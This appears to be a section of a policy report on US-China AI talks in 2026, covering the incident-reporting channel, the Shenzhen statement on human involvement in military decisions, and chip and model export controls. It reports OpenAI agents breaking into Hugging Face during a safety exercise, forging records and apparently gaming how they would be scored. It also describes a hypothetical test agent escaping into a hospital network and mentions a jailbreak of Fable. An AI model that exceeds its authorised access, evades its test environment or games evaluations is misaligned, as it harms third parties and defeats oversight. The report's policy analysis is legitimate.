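There is a fairly good case for counting New York as the first round of AI talks under Trump. Senior officials from both governments discussed AI there, both governments said so, and Bessent had said beforehand that they would. The White House later called the meeting planned for November the next exchange, which implies that one had already taken place.

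In Geneva, the two countries held an intergovernmental dialogue with delegations appointed to discuss AI. The delegations in New York, however, had come to negotiate about trade, and Xinhua presented the whole day as economic consultations. Bessent said of the AI discussion that "what we discussed was setting up a mechanism". By his account, the officials were mostly planning later talks about the risks of AI.

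The New York meeting is better described as preparation for the dialogue and as the first known official talks below presidential level on AI risks in Trump's second term. The delegations in Geneva had explained their governments' approaches to the risks, but the statements from Bessent and Xinhua do not establish that those in New York did.

### Why the Treasury led

In 2024 an official from the National Security Council and one from the State Department had led the American delegation, and a foreign ministry official had led the Chinese one. In 2026 the treasury secretary and a vice-premier responsible for economic affairs took over. A senior Trump administration official told Axios that it made sense for Bessent to lead because he and Greer were "the point guys on China".

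Fudan University offers two further reasons. David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI policy, had left in March 2026 to co-chair an advisory council, which allowed someone else to speak on the subject. The two countries' trade teams had also been discussing AI before the Beijing summit, so their existing channel was the easiest to use.

Bessent had qualifications for the job beyond his role in trade. He had helped repair relations between the administration and Anthropic after the company's dispute with the Pentagon, and Curi and Caputo write that companies and operators of critical infrastructure trusted him. His department also had a direct interest, because analysts worried that a criminal or terrorist group could use a frontier model to disrupt the global financial system.

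China seems to have chosen He Lifeng because the United States had chosen Bessent, his usual counterpart. This made the same official responsible for AI, tariffs and rare earths. One of Reuters' sources said that Beijing might instead consider Ding Xuexiang, a more senior leader who coordinates policy on technology, AI and semiconductors. Ding would have had more authority over the Chinese companies whose models worried Washington.

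Under the new arrangement, much more senior officials led the AI talks than in Geneva, and Bessent and He had other reasons to meet regularly, even if the AI talks were going badly. China had suspended its nuclear arms talks with the United States in 2024, but walking out of economic talks would harm China considerably more.

The drawback was that the AI talks now depended on the rest of the economic relationship. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 November, shortly before the planned meeting in Shenzhen. On 21 September, Bessent would not say whether the two countries had agreed to extend it. He was also due to chair the new Board of Investment. Cory Combs of the consultancy Trivium China argues in DigiChina's collection that this would give the Treasury more say over which technologies count as sensitive. Bessent could therefore be discussing AI accidents with China while also deciding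 how much Chinese investment to allow.

The National Security Council and State Department may still have helped prepare the talks, despite the Treasury's lead. After Geneva, both governments listed the agencies that had attended, but Xinhua's report on New York names only He, Bessent and Greer. The choice of leaders matters most for subjects that economic officials do not normally handle, such as nuclear weapons, which are on neither of the agendas that Reuters reported. Defence and security officials are responsible for the questions that the Lima statement left open, about AI in warning systems and in the advice that reaches a president, and none of the officials named in New York came from either field.

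## The incident channel and the statement on military decisions (September to November 2026)

In New York, Bessent had described a line for reporting AI incidents as an American proposal. By the end of that week, both governments had announced the line and a dialogue on AI in writing, but left almost every practical detail open. Two months later, after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Bessent announced a far more ambitious understanding about AI in military decisions, but China's account of the meeting mentions no such understanding.

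### What the two governments announced in September

Late on 25 September, the last day of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House published its account of the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the passage on AI quoted in The Korea Times, the two countries had "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue".

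China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list the next day in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh of the eight points. On 28 September, China's Ministry of Commerce added some details, which Global Times reported in *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry | Chinese commerce ministry |
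|---|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | AI dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | Before the end of November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |
| Leaders | Not named | Not named | He Lifeng and Scott Bessent |
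| Earlier session | Implied by the word "next" | Implied by the word "next" | Already held |

The dialogue and the channel were announced in matching statements in two readouts, one step below a joint text. The presidents did not sign anything on AI. The difference between "by" and "in" November did not matter, because the commerce ministry's deadline fits both.

The commerce ministry's statement is the most informative of the three. In it, the ministry places the dialogue under the existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations, so for Beijing, at least, the AI talks are now formally part of the trade talks. The ministry also counts the September consultations, held from the 20th to the 23rd in New York and Washington, as the dialogue's first session. It says He and Bessent exchanged views there on the risks and benefits of AI.

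That strengthens the case for calling New York the first round. Bessent had said his discussion with He was about setting up a mechanism, and the ministry did not name any risk the two men discussed, so the exchange of views may have been short.

The foreign ministry's list ends with an agreement, separate from the eight points, that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". It does not mention AI. If an unmanned Chinese vessel rammed an American ship, officers would presumably turn to the military arrangement first, even if faulty software had caused the collision. The governments have not explained how that arrangement would work with the incident channel.

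Some observers thought China had accepted an American design. At a briefing on 28 September, a foreign reporter asked the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, whether the new mechanism was closer to the American idea. The reporter said that China had always favoured a broad, multilateral approach with ethical rules, whereas the United States wanted something limited to safety and early warnings. *AI合作机制偏美方思路*, in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, reports that Guo did not answer directly. He repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and said that China was also willing to talk to the United States. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), he calls such exchanges integral to the new relationship between the two countries.

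The reporter had a point about the channel, which Bessent had proposed. The subject of the dialogue was more of a compromise, since the Americans had gone to Geneva to discuss risks, but both governments wrote "risks and benefits".

### The dispute over "super intelligence"

Trump wants all American government documents to use the term "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. After his talks with Xi, he wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, according to Mint. The White House went further in its fact sheet and said the two leaders had agreed on the name.

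China's foreign ministry said that it respected the American wording. It added that the technology was still developing and that all parties could discuss the question and "seek consensus", which suggests that it didn't think there was a consensus yet. Beijing avoided both contradicting Trump and adopting his term.

The Chinese government kept to this in November. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the Shenzhen meeting, uses the usual Chinese term for artificial intelligence when reporting Xi's words, but a literal translation of "super intelligence" when reporting Trump's. A Chinese reader could easily conclude that the two presidents were talking about different things.

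The term is also confusing in English. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. An article by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, calls ordinary military software SI, then quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, on the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than people. It also quotes a member of Congress who wants to ban "artificial superintelligence", which in the administration's vocabulary would mean banning all AI.

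An official using the incident channel might take "SI incident" to mean an accident with some extraordinary machine, and so not report one involving a commercial AI agent. This is unlikely if officials compare the American and Chinese announcements, because "SI incidents" in one corresponds to "AI incidents" in the other. A detailed procedure would still need its own definition of the term.

### What a working channel needs

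Setting up a telephone line is easier than knowing when to use it, because a government may not know that an AI system in its own country has caused a crisis. Berkowitz notes that some people have likened the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, but that line was for leaders who already knew there was a crisis.

Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring the major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such a requirement, American officials would depend on companies to come forward voluntarily, and a company might have good reasons to wait. Bessent had said that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and a company that expects to be sued will want to consult its lawyers before telling the government anything. A Chinese company might fear punishment from its regulators.

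Compulsory reporting would also go against the administration's preference for voluntary testing and self-policing, even though it wouldn't slow research much. Before the Washington summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The day after the summit, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports.

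The governments would next have to agree on a threshold, that is, on how serious an incident must be before one side tells the other. The analysts VOA interviewed have different ideas about this:

- Triolo expects that one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.
- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, for example an accidental cyberattack by an AI system that shuts down a hospital.
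- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. If an incident affected nuclear command and control or similarly critical systems, she thinks word should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

Triolo's trigger would produce early warnings, but perhaps a great many, because agents could often stray into systems without damaging anything. Chan's would keep the line free for emergencies, but the warning might come after the damage. Sisson's distinction raises a different problem, because a government is unlikely to announce its own deliberate attack. For attacks, the channel would therefore mainly carry questions, denials, and warnings about criminals and terrorists.

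The channel would also need people to answer messages. Triolo thinks it would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Bessent and He can lead a dialogue, but neither could tell from a server's records whether a program was out of control. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the obvious American candidate, but after its evaluation of DeepSeek's models, Chinese engineers might hesitate to send it details of a weakness in a Chinese network.

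That hesitation would be reasonable, because a useful warning contains secrets. To protect themselves, the victims need to know which software flaw the agent used. The same flaw may exist in thousands of other networks, including some in the country that sends the warning. The country that receives the warning could exploit the flaw before anyone repairs it. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful even when relations are tense, but says whether it lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

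By 17 November, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### An example: an agent in a hospital network

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how long it can take to find out what has happened. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models took part in the break-in, which happened during a safety exercise. (Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, so the risk to other countries is not hypothetical.)

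The dates are in OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, at least four days after Hugging Face learned of the attack.

Suppose that a company in California is testing an agent, and that the agent leaves the test environment and enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu. If the discovery took as long as in July, events might unfold like this:

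| Day | In Chengdu | In California | What the channel could carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | The agent copies files and alters the logs, and the hospital's booking system fails for several hours | The test seems to be running normally | Nothing, because nobody knows |
| 6 | Investigators discover the break-in and trace it to rented servers in Virginia | Nobody connects the break-in with the test | A Chinese question: who is using these servers? |
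| 10 | Officials still suspect a deliberate attack | Engineers recognise their agent and shut it down | An American notification: whose agent it was, what it did and when it stopped |
| Following weeks | The hospital looks for remaining damage | The company reconstructs the agent's actions | Technical details, as far as both sides are willing to share them |

The most dangerous days in this example fall between the sixth and the tenth. The Chinese government knows that something on American soil has attacked a hospital, and the American government can truthfully say it knows nothing about the attack. A channel that carries only notifications would go unused during these days, because the American government has nothing to report. The victim's government has to be able to ask a question, and the other government must have promised to look for an answer within a fixed time, for example by requiring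 the server company to identify its customer.

Neither Bessent's "notification mechanism" nor the announcements of September mention such a duty to answer. "Communication channel" is broad enough to include one.

The example also shows a difficulty with the proposed thresholds. American officials could apply Triolo's test themselves once the company had told them that its agent had entered a foreign network, but they couldn't apply Chan's, because only people in Chengdu would know whether patients had been harmed. A rule based on access would therefore work better for the government giving notice of an incident, and a rule based on harm would work better for the government asking about one.

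Beijing might not be able to tell that such an attack was an accident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together in large numbers and forged records, as professional hackers might. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test would score them. An investigator who saw only the victim's computers would be unlikely to guess that.

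The company has the best evidence of an accident: the instructions it gave the agent, the test's design, and the step-by-step record of what the agent did. Chinese officials would want to see this evidence, but the company would regard much of it as a trade secret. The officials would also know that an intelligence agency could fabricate such records to disguise a real attack as a failed experiment.

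Some claims would be easier to check. If the notification listed the addresses and accounts the agent used, the hospital could compare them with its own records. It could also see whether the intrusions stopped when the company said it had shut the agent down. If the list proved complete and the intrusions stopped, the American explanation would be more credible, but not proven.

An open-weight model would make matters worse. If a gang in a third country attacked a hospital in Ohio with an agent built on a Chinese model, the developer would have no record of the agent to hand over. Chinese officials could truthfully deny responsibility but could offer little beyond technical advice about the model.

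### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent returned to the subject a week before he left for Shenzhen, in a speech at the sixtieth anniversary dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, presents the dialogue as newly launched, but both governments had announced it in September.

Testing was the new element. Bessent said the United States hoped to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to *【ＡＩ】美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制，防範共同風險及避免誤解* (2026), a report from the Hong Kong financial news service etnet. He also said the two sides should be able to communicate directly and warn each other quickly if a serious incident involved an AI model.

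This was a more modest aim than spreading American practices and values, which he had proposed in May, because an exchange implies that China also has practices worth hearing about. An exchange is also close to what MacCarthy and Schonander recommended, and it would partly answer China's reported question about how the United States would control the release of models like Mythos.

Gilad Abiri goes further in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business magazine Caixin. He thinks the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. If the two governments only compare practices, a company with careless tests can carry on as before. A discussion of obligations could change that, but it would require both governments to regulate, which the Trump administration has been reluctant to do.

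Bessent said that competition would continue and that Washington wanted to reduce its economic risks from China without cutting ties. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, who spoke at the same dinner, said that the two countries' joint efforts to improve AI governance were indispensable.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met on 19 November on the sidelines of the APEC summit of Pacific Rim economies, which China was hosting. Three days earlier, the US Department of Commerce had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips remotely, and China had objected. The trade truce was no longer in immediate danger, because the governments had extended it to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times.

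The Chinese account of the meeting contains two sentences about AI. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against the security risks of AI and make sure that it always remains under human control. Trump said the two sides should cooperate more on super intelligence, farm products and energy. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives Xi's sentence in English in almost the same words.

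Neither sentence is in the part of the Chinese account that records what the presidents agreed. That part includes a promise of an action plan for their "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but does not specify whether the plan will cover AI.

Trump told NBC about the conversation, saying that he and Xi both thought it would be good to set at least some minimal limits on superintelligence, according to 張's (2026) article on a Hong Kong news site, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, Trump said that they had not discussed definitions. He told Fox News that both leaders wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work together on sensible rules, according to *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN.

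At the APEC summit, however, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence and anything that would "control or stifle" it, according to VOA. He called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people had to watch. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his position with Xi's.

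The remarks conflict less than they seem to, because a limit that Washington negotiated with Beijing alone would not be "globalist". In 2025 the administration had told the United Nations that it rejected any UN control over AI but welcomed talks elsewhere. The phrase "anything to control or stifle" is much harder to reconcile with accepting a limit, since even a minimal limit controls something. Trump did not name a limit he would accept.

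### Which military decisions?

On 20 November Bessent, back from Shenzhen, gave CNBC a much more specific account. He said that Trump and Xi had agreed on the place of humans in military decisions, and called this one of the main achievements of the trip. The Straits Times quotes him at some length, and he described the agreement in three ways that do not mean the same thing:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
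- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

A rule about any military decision would be very broad. Warships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. If an AI system controlled such a gun, the rule would require a human to take part in each decision to fire, unless switching the gun on beforehand counts as taking part.

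A rule about launching major operations would be much narrower. It would allow an admiral to order a blockade and send out a thousand armed drones that then choose which ships to attack, because a human would have launched the operation. A ban on autonomy in "major military actions" would cover the drones' choices only if sinking one ship counted as a major action, rather than as a small part of one.

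Udinmwen writes that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces hope AI will let them decide and act faster than an opponent. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on whatever the AI recommends. He also thinks there are too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war, and that experts should develop them before a disaster forces them to.

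On any of these readings, the Shenzhen statement is broader than the 2024 Lima statement, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike is a major military operation, so the new statement would cover it along with conventional attacks. If Bessent's broadest version were accurate, the statement might also cover the warning systems that Lima left out, since deciding whether a missile attack is real is arguably a military decision.

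But the human role is weaker in Bessent's wording. He spoke of a human being "involved", whereas the presidents affirmed "human control" in Lima. An officer who presses a button because a screen prompts him to is involved in the decision but arguably does not control it.

### Did Xi agree to it?

The Lima statement is also much firmer than the agreement Bessent announced, because both governments put the Lima statement in writing, as Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported at the time. According to VOA, Bessent's agreement is not in any written statement released after the Shenzhen talks.

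Bessent was in a position to know, since UDN lists him among the officials who accompanied Trump in the meeting. In May he had announced a dialogue on AI that the White House left out of its written summary, and China confirmed it five days later. So when China's readout omits a point, that does not mean China denies it.

There are also reasons for doubt. Bessent had also announced a protocol in May, which China did not confirm. Beijing declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint on military AI in 2024 and abstained on AI in nuclear command and control at the United Nations in 2025, so an agreement covering all major military actions would have been a considerable change. The meeting lasted about an hour, and Trump told NBC that the two men did not discuss definitions. UDN's list of participants includes no defence minister or general from either country, though both presidents command their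 armed forces and could have made the commitment without one.

Trump, Xi and Putin also issued a joint text about nuclear risks that day, so the leaders were willing to put statements in writing. That text, or the US and Chinese governments' own summaries, could have included a sentence on humans and military AI.

Most likely, Xi said AI must always remain under human control, the Americans agreed, and Bessent understood this to include the armed forces. Taken literally, "always" includes them. If so, there was a real agreement, but Bessent gave its general principle a military meaning that Xi may or may not have intended. The Chinese government could settle the matter with one sentence from a spokesman, as it did in May.

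Bessent told CNBC that the competition for AI supremacy would not affect the understanding. He added that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that were being used in cyberattacks.

### The November round and the state of the channel

Bessent had said in September that the next AI talks would take place in Shenzhen. The analysts VOA interviewed expected the talks during or around the APEC summit but did not expect much from them. Sisson foresaw no breakthrough but thought even a modest agreement could be built on later. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do at home to reduce them. Chris McGuire had said the results of the September summit might already be near the most the relationship would allow,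 because China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up.

The presidents met in Shenzhen, but the dialogue session seems to have been set for later in November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date, and that their teams had been settling the agenda and participants in meetings and online, as part of the trade consultations. On 24 November, Caixin still described the session as due that month. It is unclear whether He and Bessent, or their deputies, met on the 27th.

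It is also unclear whether the incident channel was working by 4 December. According to etnet's report of Bessent's speech on 10 November, the two sides had already set up a mechanism for direct communication. EconoTimes, in a report on the same speech a week later, wrote that Bessent said only that either side should be able to send prompt warnings. The channel could exist in a simple form, such as telephone numbers at the US Treasury and in He's office, without the reporting rules, thresholds or technical staff that Triolo thinks it would need.

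Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

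## What each side has done about the export of chips, models and weapons

The two governments would use the incident channel only after an AI system had caused trouble abroad. Neither has publicly promised the other to keep dangerous AI systems from leaving its country.

The two governments' statements after Woodside, Geneva and Lima covered further talks, the risks of AI and nuclear decisions. In September 2026 Xinhua published a list of eight understandings between them, and the one on AI contains only the dialogue and the channel. The American fact sheet has the same two elements. Bessent's proposed protocol of May 2026 came closer to covering exports, since he wanted it to keep models from non-state actors. But China never confirmed it, and Bessent did not say it would limit exports to foreign governments or companies.

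The fact sheet offers a possible precedent for limiting dangerous exports. In a passage reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the White House noted that China had placed new export controls on two chemicals used to make fentanyl, and urged it to go further. The White House also reported that China had arrested 21 of its citizens on information from American investigators. The fact sheet describes no similar steps on AI models.

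After Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, the two governments made parallel concessions that loosened export controls. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) reports that the United States suspended its "Affiliates Rule" for a year. That rule had extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they own at least half of. China suspended a ban on selling critical minerals such as gallium and germanium to the United States.

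All the existing limits on chips, models and weapons are therefore each country's own rules, which it can change without asking the other.

### Chip controls from 2022 to the diffusion rule

Companies train advanced AI models on thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Department of Commerce that runs export controls, began requiring licences to sell such chips to China. The rule also covered chipmaking equipment and computers containing the chips (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). The bureau said it aimed to stop China from buying or making advanced chips "critical for military advantage".

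The 2022 rule covered only chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by designing versions for China that had slower connections but were still good enough to train large models. In October 2023, BIS replaced the connection-speed test with one based on performance density, which is a chip's computing power relative to its size. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* adds that the new rules extended licensing to 43 countries because Chinese buyers had been obtaining chips through intermediaries elsewhere.

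The US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of the fast memory that AI chips need and claimed authority over more foreign-made goods produced with American technology. The rules took effect on 2 December 2024, sixteen days after Biden and Xi met in Lima.

Chinese companies could still rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. A Malaysian firm could own the chips and keep them in Malaysia while a customer in Beijing used them over the internet. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said on ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls* that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

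The Biden administration issued its "diffusion rule" on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule divided the world into three groups. Eighteen countries would have almost free access to American chips, and China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes would have none. Dozens of others, including India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, could import chips up to a national limit, though companies in this middle group could obtain much more if they met American security conditions. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), a law firm's guide, compares the arrangement to Allied rationing in the First World War.

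The diffusion rule was also the first to require licences for exporting a model's trained parameters, or weights. This requirement applied only to the most advanced closed models, so a company that published its weights for anyone to download did not need a licence.

In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the administration kept the older controls on chips for China and warned data centres that training models for Chinese customers might support weapons programmes or military intelligence. But there was still no general licence requirement for renting chips to Chinese companies.

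### The H20 and the H200

The October 2023 US export rules still allowed sales of weaker chips to China, so Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers within those limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, which stopped sales. The administration reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

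By then Chinese officials were discouraging the country's companies from buying the H20. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained a hidden way to track or disable it, which Nvidia denied.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the processing performance of the H20. The following month, the Department of Commerce stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for such chips and began judging applications individually.

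Chinese orders did not follow. Lizzi Lee writes in DigiChina's collection that Beijing delayed purchases while officials argued over whether buying the chips would make the country more dependent on American technology. China's leading AI companies wanted them, particularly for work that Chinese alternatives could not handle, but security officials would accept them only as a stopgap. Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, adds in the same collection that buying Nvidia's chips also means relying on factories in Taiwan, which may be even harder for Beijing to accept.

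Their caution is understandable, because Washington had cut off the H20 with little warning in April 2025, and a company that builds its software around the H200 would risk losing its supply in the same way.

In November 2026 Bessent told CNBC that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence and that he had seen "a paucity of orders", according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne. He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, though he thought China was "probably many years behind". CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump told Fox News the United States might allow sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in two or three years, when they would no longer be the most advanced.

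### The rule of 16 November 2026

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule to close a gap in export controls that let Chinese companies rent access to advanced chips. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The same limit applies to access by companies from about twenty other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

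BIS set the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts for about 15,800 units. The limit therefore equals about 750 H200s, the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives about 330, but for a newer and more powerful chip.

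Suppose a Japanese company buys H200s and rents them to a customer in Beijing:

| What the customer rents | Units | Does the supplier need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| 500 chips in one data centre | 7.9 million | No |
| 800 chips in one data centre | 12.6 million | Yes |
| 400 chips in each of two data centres that share work | 12.6 million | Yes, because the two count as one |
| 5,000 chips, used only for a shop's product recommendations | 79 million | No, if the use qualifies for an exemption and the parties file for it |

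The rule also covers customers that train models on behalf of Chinese companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre won't identify its customers, the supplier must assume that the rule covers them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies has 90 days to obtain a licence.

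BIS also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. American companies are exempt if they report their shipments every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that a separate requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates.

The same rule formally abolished the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights. The administration extended the controls on chips while removing the only general American licence requirement for exporting models.

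The new limit could greatly reduce China's advanced computing power, depending on how well it is enforced. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that China would get nearly a third of that power from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

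China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion", Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* reports. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and called for talks, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Both ministries said the rule went against understandings between the two sides.

This accusation is hard to check. Paul Triolo writes in DigiChina's collection that the two sides pledged in Busan to avoid steps the other would see as major escalations, above all new chip controls and new limits on minerals. The Business Times describes the same bargain as tacit. The list that Xinhua published in September 2026 says the two presidents endorse the results of the trade consultations, but it doesn't include an American promise to stop tightening chip controls. China may have a fair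 complaint about a private understanding, but it hasn't pointed to a published commitment.

American officials also had complaints, since they said that China was delivering rare earth magnets more slowly than it had agreed.

### Models

Chips are physical objects that an exporter can refuse to ship. If a developer keeps a model, which is a file of numbers, on its own servers, foreigners can use it only as customers, and the developer can cut them off.

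On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

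National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known case of the US applying export controls to a particular frontier model. The controls had for years covered chips and tools, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, that let Fable find software flaws. The company said the flaws were minor and other public models could find them too. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said this order had not followed a transparent, fact-based process.

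Two weeks later, the government partly lifted the suspension, according to Nairametrics' *China moves to restrict global access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access* reports that by July the government had lifted the suspension for Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, while only selected American organisations could use Mythos.

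The order was not a response to any request from Beijing, and it probably didn't reassure Chinese officials. They worried about being attacked with a model like Mythos, but also about being unable to use one to find flaws in their own networks. A promise never to export such a model would address only the first worry.

No government could have recalled an open-weight model in this way. Even a very large model fits on an ordinary hard drive, so copies spread as soon as the weights are public. The developer can delete its own copy and publish a safer version, but the old files stay on thousands of other computers. A user with modest skills can retrain the model to answer questions the developer trained it to refuse, and criminals will ignore any licence terms that forbid criminal use.

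Chip controls do little to stop gangs from using frontier models. Training a model takes thousands of chips, but a gang can run a finished model on a few rented machines.

Keeping an open-weight model from non-state actors requires action before its release. The developer could test the model for dangerous abilities and publish it only if it passes, or first offer access through its own servers for a few months. Bessent's protocol would have needed a rule of this kind to work, as would any promise not to export dangerous models.

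Beijing may be moving, for its own reasons, towards limits on overseas access to the most advanced Chinese AI models. China's Ministry of Commerce discussed such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai in June and July 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The discussions covered both open-weight and closed models. Officials also considered making leaks or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who may invest in Chinese AI start-ups.

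Two of Reuters' sources said the limits might apply only to future models, which would make sense because existing ones cannot be recalled. It was unclear whether the ministry would adopt the limits at all.

The ministry's plans fit a wider effort to keep Chinese technology in China. In April China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, and in May Beijing tightened its rules on overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data.

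If China stops publishing its best models, terrorists and criminal gangs will find it harder to obtain them. That might prevent more misuse than anything the two governments have agreed on. But foreign companies that rely on cheap Chinese models would lose access to the newest ones. China could also drop the policy as soon as its companies needed foreign users again, and the United States would have no grounds to complain.

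### The dispute over distillation

A company can also obtain some of a model's abilities without its weights. In distillation, engineers send a strong model a very large number of questions and train their own model on the answers. Many companies legitimately distill their own models, but American companies generally forbid customers from using their models' answers to build a competitor.

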